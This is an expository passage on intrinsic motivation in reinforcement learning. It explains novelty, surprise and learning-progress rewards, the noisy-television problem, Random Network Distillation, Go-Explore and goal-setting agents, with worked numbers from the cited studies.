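Whether or not exploration counts as a drive, we still need to explain why evolution would make it rewarding. Barto offers an explanation by placing extrinsic and intrinsic rewards on a continuum, and Singh and colleagues, including Barto, support it with two simulations.

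Their method, the optimal reward framework, separates an agent's reward from its fitness. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole life, and in nature it would correspond to reproductive success. The agent never sees this score and learns only from its reward. The best reward function is the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one agent's life as it learns from reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over many lives in different environments. The "arg max" is the r that gives the highest average fitness.

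In their first experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of its four corners. The boxes stayed in place during each life but could change corners between lives. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and eat the prey on the next step, before it escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned points based on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open, half-open or closed. In one version of the experiment, a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

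In both versions, agents ate more often with the best reward function than with the best one that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten. When food was always available, a hungry agent gained 0.1 or 0.2 points for having just opened a box. When food came late, a hungry agent lost 0.05 points on most steps but only 0.01 after opening a box. That small difference kept the agent opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps, so it had already learned to open boxes when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

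The best eating-only reward also deducted a little for every step the agent was hungry. This deduction makes untried actions look better than familiar ones, which encourages exploration. Without it, an eating-only reward did far worse. A well-chosen penalty for hunger can therefore produce exploration, although rewarding play directly worked better.

In the second experiment, a worm lay at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent couldn't see a worm until it reached it, and it planned using a model that took no account of where it had already looked. Its reward was

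r = β₁ × fed + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where "fed" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The bracket is 0 for an action repeated at once and 0.9 for one the agent last took ten steps ago.

An agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. Agents with the best reward function ate about 409. That function weighted eating by β₁ = 0.147 and the time since an action was last taken by β₂ = 0.989, so an action last taken ten steps ago earned about six times as much as eating. The reward for an action recovers the longer the agent goes without taking it, as an appetite does, unlike the 1/√n bonus for visiting a room.

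Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Even eating and sex only predict reproductive success, though more closely than play does. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best to care only about its number of descendants. Creatures without that understanding benefit from also caring about intermediate steps.

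The simulations show that a reward for exploring can help agents get more food. They don't show that evolution would produce such a reward, since the researchers chose which features a reward function could include. They also can't answer White's question, because eating is itself a non-terminating reward in both experiments. The agents are hungry again one step after each meal, and every extra worm adds to their fitness. The continuum is about why a reward exists, so it doesn't address White's contrast, which is about when a reward stops.

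### A crossword, a detective novel and a new maze

Kaplan and Oudeyer list crosswords among intrinsically motivated activities, but a crossword has a clearer ending than most meals. Each answer settles a clue, and the puzzle is finished when the solver fills the last square. She has no wish to solve the same crossword again, but she may well start another straight away, and choose a harder one if the easy ones have become dull.

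The reader of a detective novel wants to know who the murderer is, which is specific curiosity. But he reads through chapters that add suspects rather than turning to the last page, so he wants more than to reduce his uncertainty. An information gap explains why he finds it hard to stop before the end, and a preference for moderate uncertainty helps explain why he doesn't skip ahead.

A fed rat in a new maze doesn't need food or the answer to any particular question, but it still explores. It tends to enter the parts it has visited least recently, and it loses interest as the maze becomes familiar. White's description fits this case best. But the rat would probably explore more if it were hungry, and the behavior of the monkeys behind the door suggests that a long time in a bare cage would have a similar effect.

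In all three cases, interest in one thing can run out while the urge to explore remains. This part of White's contrast is still correct. Hunger returns after the body has used up its food, but curiosity can return as soon as there is something new to investigate. Learning can also raise the level of complexity that an animal prefers, so reaching that level doesn't satisfy the urge permanently. How long exploration lasts therefore depends heavily on how much is left to investigate in the surroundings, and a crossword solver who can buy another puzzle has more left than a rat with only one maze.

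## Novelty and surprise as reward

A programmer can imitate a rat that loses interest in a familiar object by giving an agent a reward that shrinks with experience. The reward can measure novelty, which is how seldom the agent has met something before, or surprise, which is how badly the agent predicted it. The two often occur together, but not always, and whether the reward fades depends largely on which one it measures. The hundredth toss of a coin isn't novel, because the agent has seen both faces many times, but it is as hard to predict as the first. If the patrolling robot enters a room for the first time and finds it exactly as the floor plan showed, the room is novel but not surprising.

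### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is the one the robot earned for visiting rooms, with a weight β that sets how much exploration is worth compared with the task:

bonus = β/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has been in a state, or has taken a particular action there. The bonus uses a square root because, when an agent estimates an action's average reward from n attempts, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent knows least. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2008 method by Strehl and Littman that adds this bonus to the estimated reward of every action and has a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy.

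The guarantee depends on how fast the bonus fades. By the hundredth visit, a bonus of β/n is only a tenth of β/√n. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no method whose bonus is at most β/n can guarantee near-optimal behavior, because the agent explores too little. With the slower-fading β/√n, the bonus shrinks with each visit, but the total still grows without limit. If β = 1, the bonuses for the first 100 visits to a room add up to about 18.6 points, and those for the first 10,000 add up to about 198.5.

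Counting stops working when no state ever comes up twice. On a video game screen, one moved pixel makes a new image. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They compute it from a density model, a program that gives each image a probability based on the images it has processed so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image just before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of this image among n̂ images in all, then

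ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose one look at an image raises the model's probability for it from 0.125 to 0.16. The pseudo-count is 0.125 × 0.84 / 0.035 = 3, as if the agent had seen the image in 3 of 24 observations. If the probability rises only to 0.126, the pseudo-count is about 109, because the model had almost nothing left to learn about the image. Seeing one image also raises the probability of similar images, so a screen the agent has never seen can still count as fairly familiar.

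Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in proportion to the actual number of crossings but stayed well below that number.

Whether this bonus fades depends on the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly as time passes. For example, if a model always shifts 1 per cent of its probability to the latest image, an image that makes up a tenth of what the agent sees will have a pseudo-count of about 9.9 whether the agent has seen it a thousand times or a million, so its bonus stops fading.

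The standard test for these methods was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves between rooms collecting keys, torches and other objects. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain that the agent earns points only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. An agent that acts at random therefore gets almost no reward to learn from. In 2016 most published agents averaged close to zero points. With the pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

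### Predicting the result of an action

A reward for surprise needs a prediction to compare with what happens. If the prediction is of the next camera image, a robot could earn reward by watching rain run down a window, since it can't predict each drop. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by filtering the image first.

The module's encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, called features. An inverse model predicts which action the agent took, using the features from before and after the step. Training the encoder to help with this prediction makes it keep whatever the agent's actions affect and drop the rain, which doesn't help predict the action. A forward model predicts the next features from the current ones and the chosen action, and the agent's reward is the squared error of this prediction.

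This reward fades for anything the agent can affect and learn to predict, such as which way a door swings, but it persists when the agent triggers an outcome it can't predict. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how researchers exposed this weakness by giving an agent a remote control for a television. The next picture is random, but a change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button, so training favors an encoder that keeps information about the picture.

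### Random Network Distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack necessary information or capacity, or training may fail to find the best version of the model. Only the lack of examples is a sign of novelty. The paper's method gives the agent a prediction problem that has no randomness and that the model is capable of solving perfectly, which removes the second and third causes.

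The programmer first creates a neural network with random weights and freezes it. This target network turns an observation x into a list of numbers f(x), which mean nothing but are always the same for the same observation. A second network, the predictor f̂, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor does well on observations like those in its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this by training the predictor on images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the second digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every input, which would end the bonus everywhere, but ordinary training did not generalize that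 far.

The bonus fades for any observation that keeps recurring, even at unpredictable times, and lasts longer for observations that remain rare. Once the agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

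They also treated the end of a game differently for points and for novelty. In the learning target from the first section, their agent sets d to 1 at "game over" when it estimates future points, but keeps d at 0 when it estimates future bonuses. It learns the two values separately and adds them. If "game over" also ended future bonuses, the agent would avoid a risky jump towards a possible secret room, even though failing would only mean replaying a familiar part of the game. If points also carried over to the next game, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. In runs without game points, agents whose bonus carried over explored more rooms, and one run reached 21. When agents also received game points, those whose bonus carried over still explored more rooms but had a similar average score.

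In the main comparison on Montezuma's Revenge, the method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for the average human. One longer run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and reached 17,500 points. On Pitfall, where rewards are even rarer, the agent found none.

Finishing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge requires planning that the bonus did not encourage. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room is behind two doors. The agent therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus works for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for decisions coordinated over a long time.

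### Rewards for watching noise

Information theory defines the surprise of an event as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to it. An agent that knows a coin is fair assigns p = 1/2 to each outcome, so every toss has a surprise of one bit. The agent has nothing to learn from the tosses, but a reward for surprise still gives it one bit per toss forever. At one toss per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 10 bits.

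Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss also pays one bit, but it tells the agent which coin it has, and every later toss pays nothing. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use an identity that separates the two cases:

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible surprise

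Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about how its world works. Irreducible surprise is the unpredictability that would remain if it already knew. Every toss of the fair coin has 0 bits of information gain and 1 bit of irreducible surprise, while the first toss of the double-sided coin has the reverse. A reward for surprise is the sum of the two quantities, so it is the same for both tosses.

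A count bonus works for the coin because after 100 tosses each face has come up about 50 times and its bonus has fallen to about 0.14. It works less well for richer noise, such as television static, which almost never repeats a picture. A bonus that counts each picture separately would never fade, so an agent that should be exploring stays to watch the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*, it emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991.

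*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) tested this literally by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Some of the curious agents predicted features learned with an inverse model, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and others predicted random features. The television drastically slowed learning in the maze, but with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the extrinsic reward consistently.

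Ordinary randomness can have the same effect. In the Random Network Distillation experiments, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on forward prediction error in Montezuma's Revenge. It averaged 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent in a doorway couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through. The *Large-Scale Study* adds that the problem can occur even without randomness if the agent's model is too weak or its view is incomplete.

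One remedy is to reward learning progress, the subject of the next section. Savinov and colleagues proposed another in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018). Their agent keeps a memory of observations from the current episode, and a trained network judges whether the agent could reach its present observation from any of them in a few steps. The agent earns a bonus only if the network judges that it could not. Changing the channel takes one button press, so it should earn nothing, while reaching a distant corridor should earn a bonus. The memory starts empty in each episode, so the same corridor earns a bonus again in the next one. The agent outperformed the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in visually rich 3D environments, and Savinov and colleagues say the method overcomes the "couch-potato" behavior of earlier curious agents.

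*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* estimates how much of the prediction error comes from noise and subtracts it. Furutanpey and Dustdar go further by rewarding information gain and penalizing irreducible surprise, so that an agent with nothing left to learn prefers predictable places. Information gain is hard to measure in practice. They first tried to estimate it from disagreement among several networks, but the networks agreed so closely that the signal was near one ten-millionth, so the working version uses a visit count instead.

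Random Network Distillation was also meant to solve this problem. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested it in a maze against SGCRL, a method in which the agent learns to reach a single goal without a novelty bonus. With a noisy television in one room, success fell modestly, by about 11 per cent for Random Network Distillation and about 8 per cent for SGCRL. The agent with the bonus spent two to four times as long in the television room as the SGCRL agent. It visited 91 per cent of the possible states, compared with 36 per cent for SGCRL, but many of its extra states differed only in what was on the screen. The frozen target network in Random Network Distillation makes the answer predictable for any given picture, but it doesn't stop the television from producing new pictures.

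### When the bonus runs out too soon

A bonus that fades reliably can fail in the opposite way. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe intrinsic reward as a resource that the agent uses up. Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It learns its way through half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze, finds fresh bonuses there and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers plenty of reward, but the agent has used up the bonuses along the path to it. The agent's network has probably also forgotten the path, because training on new experience tends to overwrite old skills.

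Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment. Restoring the bonus over time might bring the agent back, much as the reward for long-neglected actions did in Singh and colleagues' worm experiment. But Ecoffet and colleagues warn that the agent could then repeat the fruitless process indefinitely.

Even an agent that remembers a promising place may fail to get back there, a problem that *First return, then explore* (2020) calls derailment. Most agents explore partly by replacing some of their chosen actions with random ones. If reaching a ledge takes 100 exact moves and each has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong this way, the agent will succeed on only about 0.6 per cent of attempts. Making random actions less likely makes the return easier, but the paper points out that the agent then explores very little once it arrives.

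Go-Explore addresses both problems with an archive. It shrinks each game screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that look the same at this size as one cell. It then repeatedly picks a cell from the archive, returns to it without taking random actions, explores from there, and stores any new cells it finds and how to reach them. It favors cells that seem promising, such as those it has seldom visited, but every cell keeps some chance of selection, so the agent can still return to a frontier it abandoned. In a second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best runs under random disturbances.

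On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points without game-specific knowledge, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods based on intrinsic motivation. When it defined cells by features such as the character's position and room number, it averaged 666,474, and its best run passed 18 million. With similar information it averaged 59,494 on Pitfall, where no earlier method had scored above zero unless it used human demonstrations or was tested without randomness.

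These scores don't isolate the effect of fixing detachment, because Go-Explore could return to a cell by restoring a saved game state, while Burda and colleagues' agent had to play from the start with random action repeats. A robot in a real building can't restore a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues present detachment and derailment as hypotheses about why the earlier methods fell short.

Both sets of scores are now dated, and newer tests of novelty and surprise aren't always comparable with them. In *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026) measure novelty by how badly a network reconstructs an image and surprise by how badly a group of models predicts the next one. They add both measures to the task reward and use them to choose which memories the agent learns from. They report faster learning on five simulated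 control tasks, such as balancing a pole and running. These results are useful evidence about efficiency, but they don't show whether the combination could find a reward that takes hundreds of exact moves to reach.

### The alarm that may never ring

In the maze tests, an agent may perform badly because its reward is flawed or because it hasn't yet learned to maximise it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, separate these explanations by asking what a perfect maximiser would do.

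Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first move is a permanent choice between inspection and play. If it chooses inspection, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off. If it chooses play, it gets a random symbol instead and the display stays on, showing a digit the agent controls with buttons and a color the machine picks by a fair coin toss. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It knows from the start how the display works, so the only thing to find out is whether and when the alarm will ring.

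Viteri and colleagues define one policy as exploring at least as well as another if its records, given enough time, can be converted into records that statistically match the other's. The conversion must work in every possible world without knowledge of which one is real. By this definition, inspection is strictly better exploration than play. Inspection records can be converted into play records by tossing coins for the missing colors and copying the alarm observations. The reverse conversion fails because, even after a thousand silent steps, the alarm might ring later or never ring, so the converter can only guess what inspection would have revealed. If the agent inspects with probability s, the unavoidable worst-case error is (1 − s)/2, or one half for an agent that always plays.

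A count bonus still favors play over inspection. Viteri and colleagues analyse a version with four possible observations, labelled 0 to 3, where seeing one that has already occurred N times gives a reward of 1/√(N + 1). After inspection, a blank display and a silent alarm both give 0, so the agent ever sees at most two other labels. Over 100 steps it earns at most about 20.6 points. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the right button sees labels 2 and 3 about 25 times each and earns about 30 points. Play earns more because the bonus for each label shrinks with repetition and play spreads the visits over more labels. For any time limit of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips inspection. With no time limit, all policies tie, because they all earn an infinite total and an average that falls to zero.

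A reward for surprise favors play for a simpler reason. The first observation gives a reward of 2 bits in both modes, since all four labels are equally likely. The reward is the same even though one of those bits is about the alarm if the agent inspects, and both are noise if it plays. After that, each new color during play gives one more bit, while the blank display gives nothing. With γ = 0.9, the colors add about 4.7 bits to the return. Play is optimal for every discount factor below 1, so making the agent more patient doesn't help. A reward for empowerment, the maximum information that the agent's actions can carry about its future observations, also favors play, because the buttons control something only while the display is on.

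### Rewards for changing beliefs

An agent can instead receive reward for changing its beliefs about which world it is in. Let q be the probability it gives a world before an observation and p the probability after it. Viteri and colleagues compare four measures of this change, each summed over all possible worlds: information gain, p log₂(p/q); the Brier reward, (p − q)²; the Absolute reward, |p − q|; and the Hellinger reward, (√p − √q)². Colors picked by a known coin toss don't change the agent's beliefs, so they yield no reward. For every discount factor below 1, all four rewards favor inspection.

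A second example separates them. There are sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four unknown bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or it can learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Without discounting, the two options pay as follows:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
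| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

The Absolute and Hellinger rewards give an agent more reward for learning less. Under the Absolute reward, learning one bit always gives a reward of 1, because it rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others. Three one-bit steps give a total of 3, while one jump to certainty gives only 1.875. Under both rewards, the three steps still give more than the jump for any discount factor of 0.9 or higher.

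Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their expected totals depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and the end. The steps in between cancel, as the drive reductions did for the undiscounted homeostatic agent. Viteri and colleagues prove that both undiscounted totals increase with every strict gain in exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. The same is true of the total rise in any continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. Strict convexity means that any observation that can change those beliefs raises the function on average.

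The alarm violates the condition on the number of worlds, because each possible delay is a separate world. Without discounting or a time limit, every policy gains the same 2 bits of information, since even an agent that only waits will, on average, end up with almost no uncertainty. With a finite time limit or a discount factor below 1, information gain and the Brier reward favor inspection again, because inspecting gives the agent the information sooner.

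Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict gain for any set of worlds. It adds up how badly an agent's records reproduce those of a long list of other policies, but they prove that no algorithm can compute such a score in every case. They tested a short-horizon version on 22 small sets of worlds, where it beat the Brier reward in 18, tied in two and lost in two. It never won in an earlier benchmark, and they don't claim it is better in general.

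These proofs all concern optimal policies, not training runs. An agent that eventually settles on play may have tried inspection in earlier episodes, and its training data would still contain what it saw then. The alarm environment also makes the first choice permanent, whereas an agent in a maze can walk away from the television. This may partly explain why some agents in the *Large-Scale Study* eventually reached the reward.

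## Competence and learning progress as reward

One remedy for the noisy-television problem is to reward an agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. An agent watching static then earns no reward, because it never gets better at predicting the next picture. This reward is called learning progress, the rate at which an agent's prediction errors or failed attempts at a task decrease. Progress on tasks is close to what psychologists mean by competence, although they use that word for several different things.

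### Being good, getting better and facing a challenge

A pianist who plays an easy piece perfectly every evening is competent. A pianist whose mistakes drop from ten a page to five is becoming more competent, and one who picks a piece slightly beyond their ability has found a suitable challenge.

These three rewards differ in when they stop. An agent rewarded for its success rate on each attempt will collect 1 point per attempt forever once it has mastered an easy task. An agent rewarded only for increases in its success rate earns nothing more once practice stops helping. A reward that peaks at a success rate of one half, which seems to encourage suitable challenges, could also continue forever without any learning, because an agent that guesses coin tosses succeeds half the time.

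Oudeyer and Kaplan chose progress when they formalized flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for the pleasure of activities that are neither too easy nor too difficult. A programmer could mark out the right level of difficulty with two thresholds, but they considered thresholds fragile and hard to tune. Their reward for attempting a goal is

r = ⟨ℓ earlier⟩ − ⟨ℓ now⟩

Here ℓ is how far the agent ends up from the goal, and the angle brackets mean an average over several attempts. The reward is highest for a goal that the agent misses at first but quickly learns to reach.

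Self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, treats competence as a basic human need. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence via Computational Intrinsic Motivation*, build on an analysis of the theory's texts that found four facets of this need. They match each facet to formulas from reinforcement learning:

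| Facet of competence | Matching formulas |
|---|---|
| Effectance: seeing that one's action has consequences | Change in the agent's observations, divided by the square root of its visits to the new state |
| Skill use: having a chance to use a skill, or using one | Learning progress, to choose a skill; or how clearly the agent's state reveals which skill it is using |
| Task performance: doing well, at a task that requires skill | Closeness to a self-chosen goal; or learning progress, to choose goals of suitable difficulty |
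| Capacity growth: having stronger skills, or more of them | Learning progress, for strength; or a bonus for goals the agent rarely chooses, for range |

The formulas make explicit some choices that the verbal theory leaves open. White's concept of effectance required consequences to be novel, but this requirement is absent from recent texts on self-determination theory. Dividing the reward by the square root of the number of visits restores it. Without the division, an agent could keep earning the same reward by flicking a light switch. The formulas also show what an agent must be able to do before it can feel competent, such as distinguishing its own effects from other events and telling its skills apart.

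Learning progress appears in three of the four rows. Lintunen and colleagues think that a formula fitting several facets supports the theory's treatment of competence as one need, but they find it unclear how effectance, doing well at a task and gaining new skills relate to one another. The pianist with the easy piece does well without making any progress, which suggests that at least two needs are involved. The matches are based on comparing definitions, and Lintunen and colleagues call for experiments with people and machines to test them.

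### How Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity works

A drop in prediction error does not always indicate learning progress. Suppose a robot tries to predict how a leaf will move in the wind, then turns to a white wall and predicts that it will stay white. Its error drops sharply, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and Kaplan use this example to show why a robot should compare its errors only across similar situations.

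In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) built Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, an algorithm that learns which situations are similar. It stores each experience as a list of numbers giving the robot's sensor readings, its motor settings and what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belong to a single region. Once a region holds 250 experiences, the algorithm splits it in two. It picks a sensor or motor variable and a cutting point, such as a sound frequency of 0.35, so that the outcomes within each half vary as little as possible.

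Each region has its own predictor and list of past errors. To measure progress in a region, the algorithm averages about 25 recent errors and subtracts the result from the same average taken 15 predictions earlier. When a region splits, both halves inherit its list of errors, so the algorithm can measure progress in each half immediately.

To choose an action, the robot generates a set of candidates and finds the region each falls into. It usually picks the candidate whose region has shown the most progress recently, but it sometimes acts at random, which keeps adding experiences to regions it would otherwise neglect. In these experiments the robot maximized only the next reward (a discount factor of 0), a simplification Oudeyer and colleagues made so that the reward's effects would be easier to interpret.

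### What the robots learned first

They first tested the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. The robot had to predict its distance from a toy after each action, and the toy responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, so the robot could not learn to predict the distance. Another made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. A third made the toy stop, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds. The robot could learn to predict the distance in this case too, but it took longer.

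The robot acted at random for about 250 steps, until the first region split. It then concentrated on sounds that brought the toy closer. Once it could predict those well, it switched to sounds that stopped the toy, while varying its own wheel speeds. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random.

Across 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that always acted at random, and it ended with a lower average error. The random robot was ahead at first because the curious one spent its early steps on the easier sounds.

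The second experiment used a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash with its leg. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, but could not walk. Its sensors detected only whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. It started with no information about which movements affected which toys.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot's activities appeared in this order:

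1. acting at random
2. looking around
3. biting in all directions
4. bashing in all directions
5. looking closely at one object
6. biting the toy that could be bitten
7. bashing the toy that could be bashed

Nobody programmed this order or rewarded the robot for a successful bite. The order roughly follows the number of motor settings each activity has. Looking has two, biting adds one, and bashing adds two. When the robot has fewer settings to learn, its predictions can start improving sooner.

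A run on the real robot took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from recordings of several thousand of its actions and ran it 200 times. In 34 per cent of these runs, the robot focused on looking first, then tried both biting and bashing without the right toy before using them on the right one. It reached a period of frequent successful biting in every run, and a period of frequent successful bashing in 78 per cent. The order was therefore a tendency, and in some runs bashing came before biting. The researchers also made the task easier by supplying ready-made movements and letting the toys come to rest before each new action.

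### Agents that set their own goals

Accurate prediction does not guarantee skill. A robot could predict perfectly that it will miss a ball and still be unable to catch it. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore describe a second type of agent, which chooses a goal and acts until it reaches it or runs out of time. The agent receives a reward for progress only when the attempt ends. Researchers call agents that set their own goals autotelic.

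In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained an autotelic language-model agent in Little-Zoo, a text-only world in which the goals are written instructions. Each goal's completion test returns 1 if the agent satisfies the instruction within a fixed number of steps and 0 otherwise. The agent usually picks a goal with probability proportional to the absolute change in its estimated success rate on that goal, but sometimes picks at random.

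Learning progress, the change in an agent's competence at a goal over time, is difficult to estimate when there are many goals. The agent could retest itself on every goal, which is slow. It could instead update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, but it would then miss any improvement that may come from practising other goals. MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the agent's language model to predict the agent's success on any goal, then compares the current prediction with one from an earlier saved version. Because the copy represents similar instructions in similar ways, practice on one goal also updates the estimates for related goals.

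This was the only method tested that let the agent master every goal in Little-Zoo without expert help. It performed about as well as a method that relied on experts to group the goals. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) bases the choice of task on a combination of progress on each task and the energy the learner consumes.

CURIOUS, a 2019 system that Lintunen and colleagues also discuss, controls a robotic arm that moves cubes. It divides its goals into N groups and picks group i with probability

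p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|)

LPᵢ is the recent change in the agent's success rate on group i, and ε is the probability that the agent ignores progress and picks a group at random. If three groups have changes of 0.2, −0.1 and 0, and ε is 0.4, the agent picks them about 53, 33 and 13 per cent of the time. The formula uses absolute values, so the agent also returns to the group where its success rate is falling.

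The formula has no option to stop setting goals. If progress is zero in every group, the fraction becomes 0/0, and the programmer has to supply another rule, such as picking at random. In MAGELLAN, an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of steps, but training ends only after the number of episodes the researchers set in advance. The agent gets a completion signal when it reaches a goal, but never gets one for choosing goals.

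Children also combine definite goals with open-ended choice. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds could take pencils from a wall, some within easy reach and others only by jumping. Most took an easy one when told to fetch a pencil, but they preferred to jump when told to play a game to get one. Both tasks ended once the child had a pencil, but the children who were playing chose a harder goal than they needed to.

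Gershman proposes choosing goals by the prediction errors that the agent expects, meaning how much better or worse things will go than it estimated. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. If the estimates stay fixed while the agent pursues the goal, the discounted sum of its prediction errors is

U = V − V̂

V is the true value of the agent's current state for this goal, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of V. If V is 0.9 and V̂ is 0.5, then U is 0.4. Once the agent has corrected its estimate, U is 0 and the goal is no longer attractive. An agent that only maximized value would stay at the end of a maze collecting reward if nothing ended the episode, whereas Gershman's agent would move on to a new goal. He intends the agent to keep moving on to new goals indefinitely, but he has not yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm.

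### How much reward one activity can give

Suppose an agent's error in one activity falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.6, where it stays. Its reward for learning progress is the drop in error at each step, so it receives 0.2, then 0.1, then 0 from then on. These rewards add up to 0.3, which is the first error minus the last. The errors in between cancel, as the drives did for the undiscounted homeostatic agent.

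An error cannot be negative, so the total reward from one activity cannot exceed its initial error, which is 0.9 in the example. This bound is derived here from the definition of the reward and is not a published theorem. Discounting doesn't raise the bound, as with the homeostatic agent.

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity has a higher limit on total reward because it compares average errors 15 predictions apart, and so counts each fall in error about 15 times. Splitting a region also creates two new regions that can each give reward, but the total for any one region is finite. The total from a count bonus of 1/√n grows without limit, even if the agent keeps revisiting a single room.

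Ten activities that each start with an error of 0.9 can give at most 9 points in total under the simple formula. Learning progress is therefore a non-terminating reward only if the world keeps supplying new activities that the agent can learn. In a world with a finite set of activities, the reward runs out, and exploration lasts no longer than learning does, apart from any random actions the programmer has added.

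A reward of zero can have several causes, so it does not show that the agent has finished learning. In the example, the agent stops improving at an error of 0.6, perhaps because the remaining error is noise or because its model is too simple. It would also earn zero if it had mastered the activity or if the activity were still far too difficult. An agent that abandons an activity at the first zero may miss something it could have learned later.

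### Forgetting, relearning and false progress

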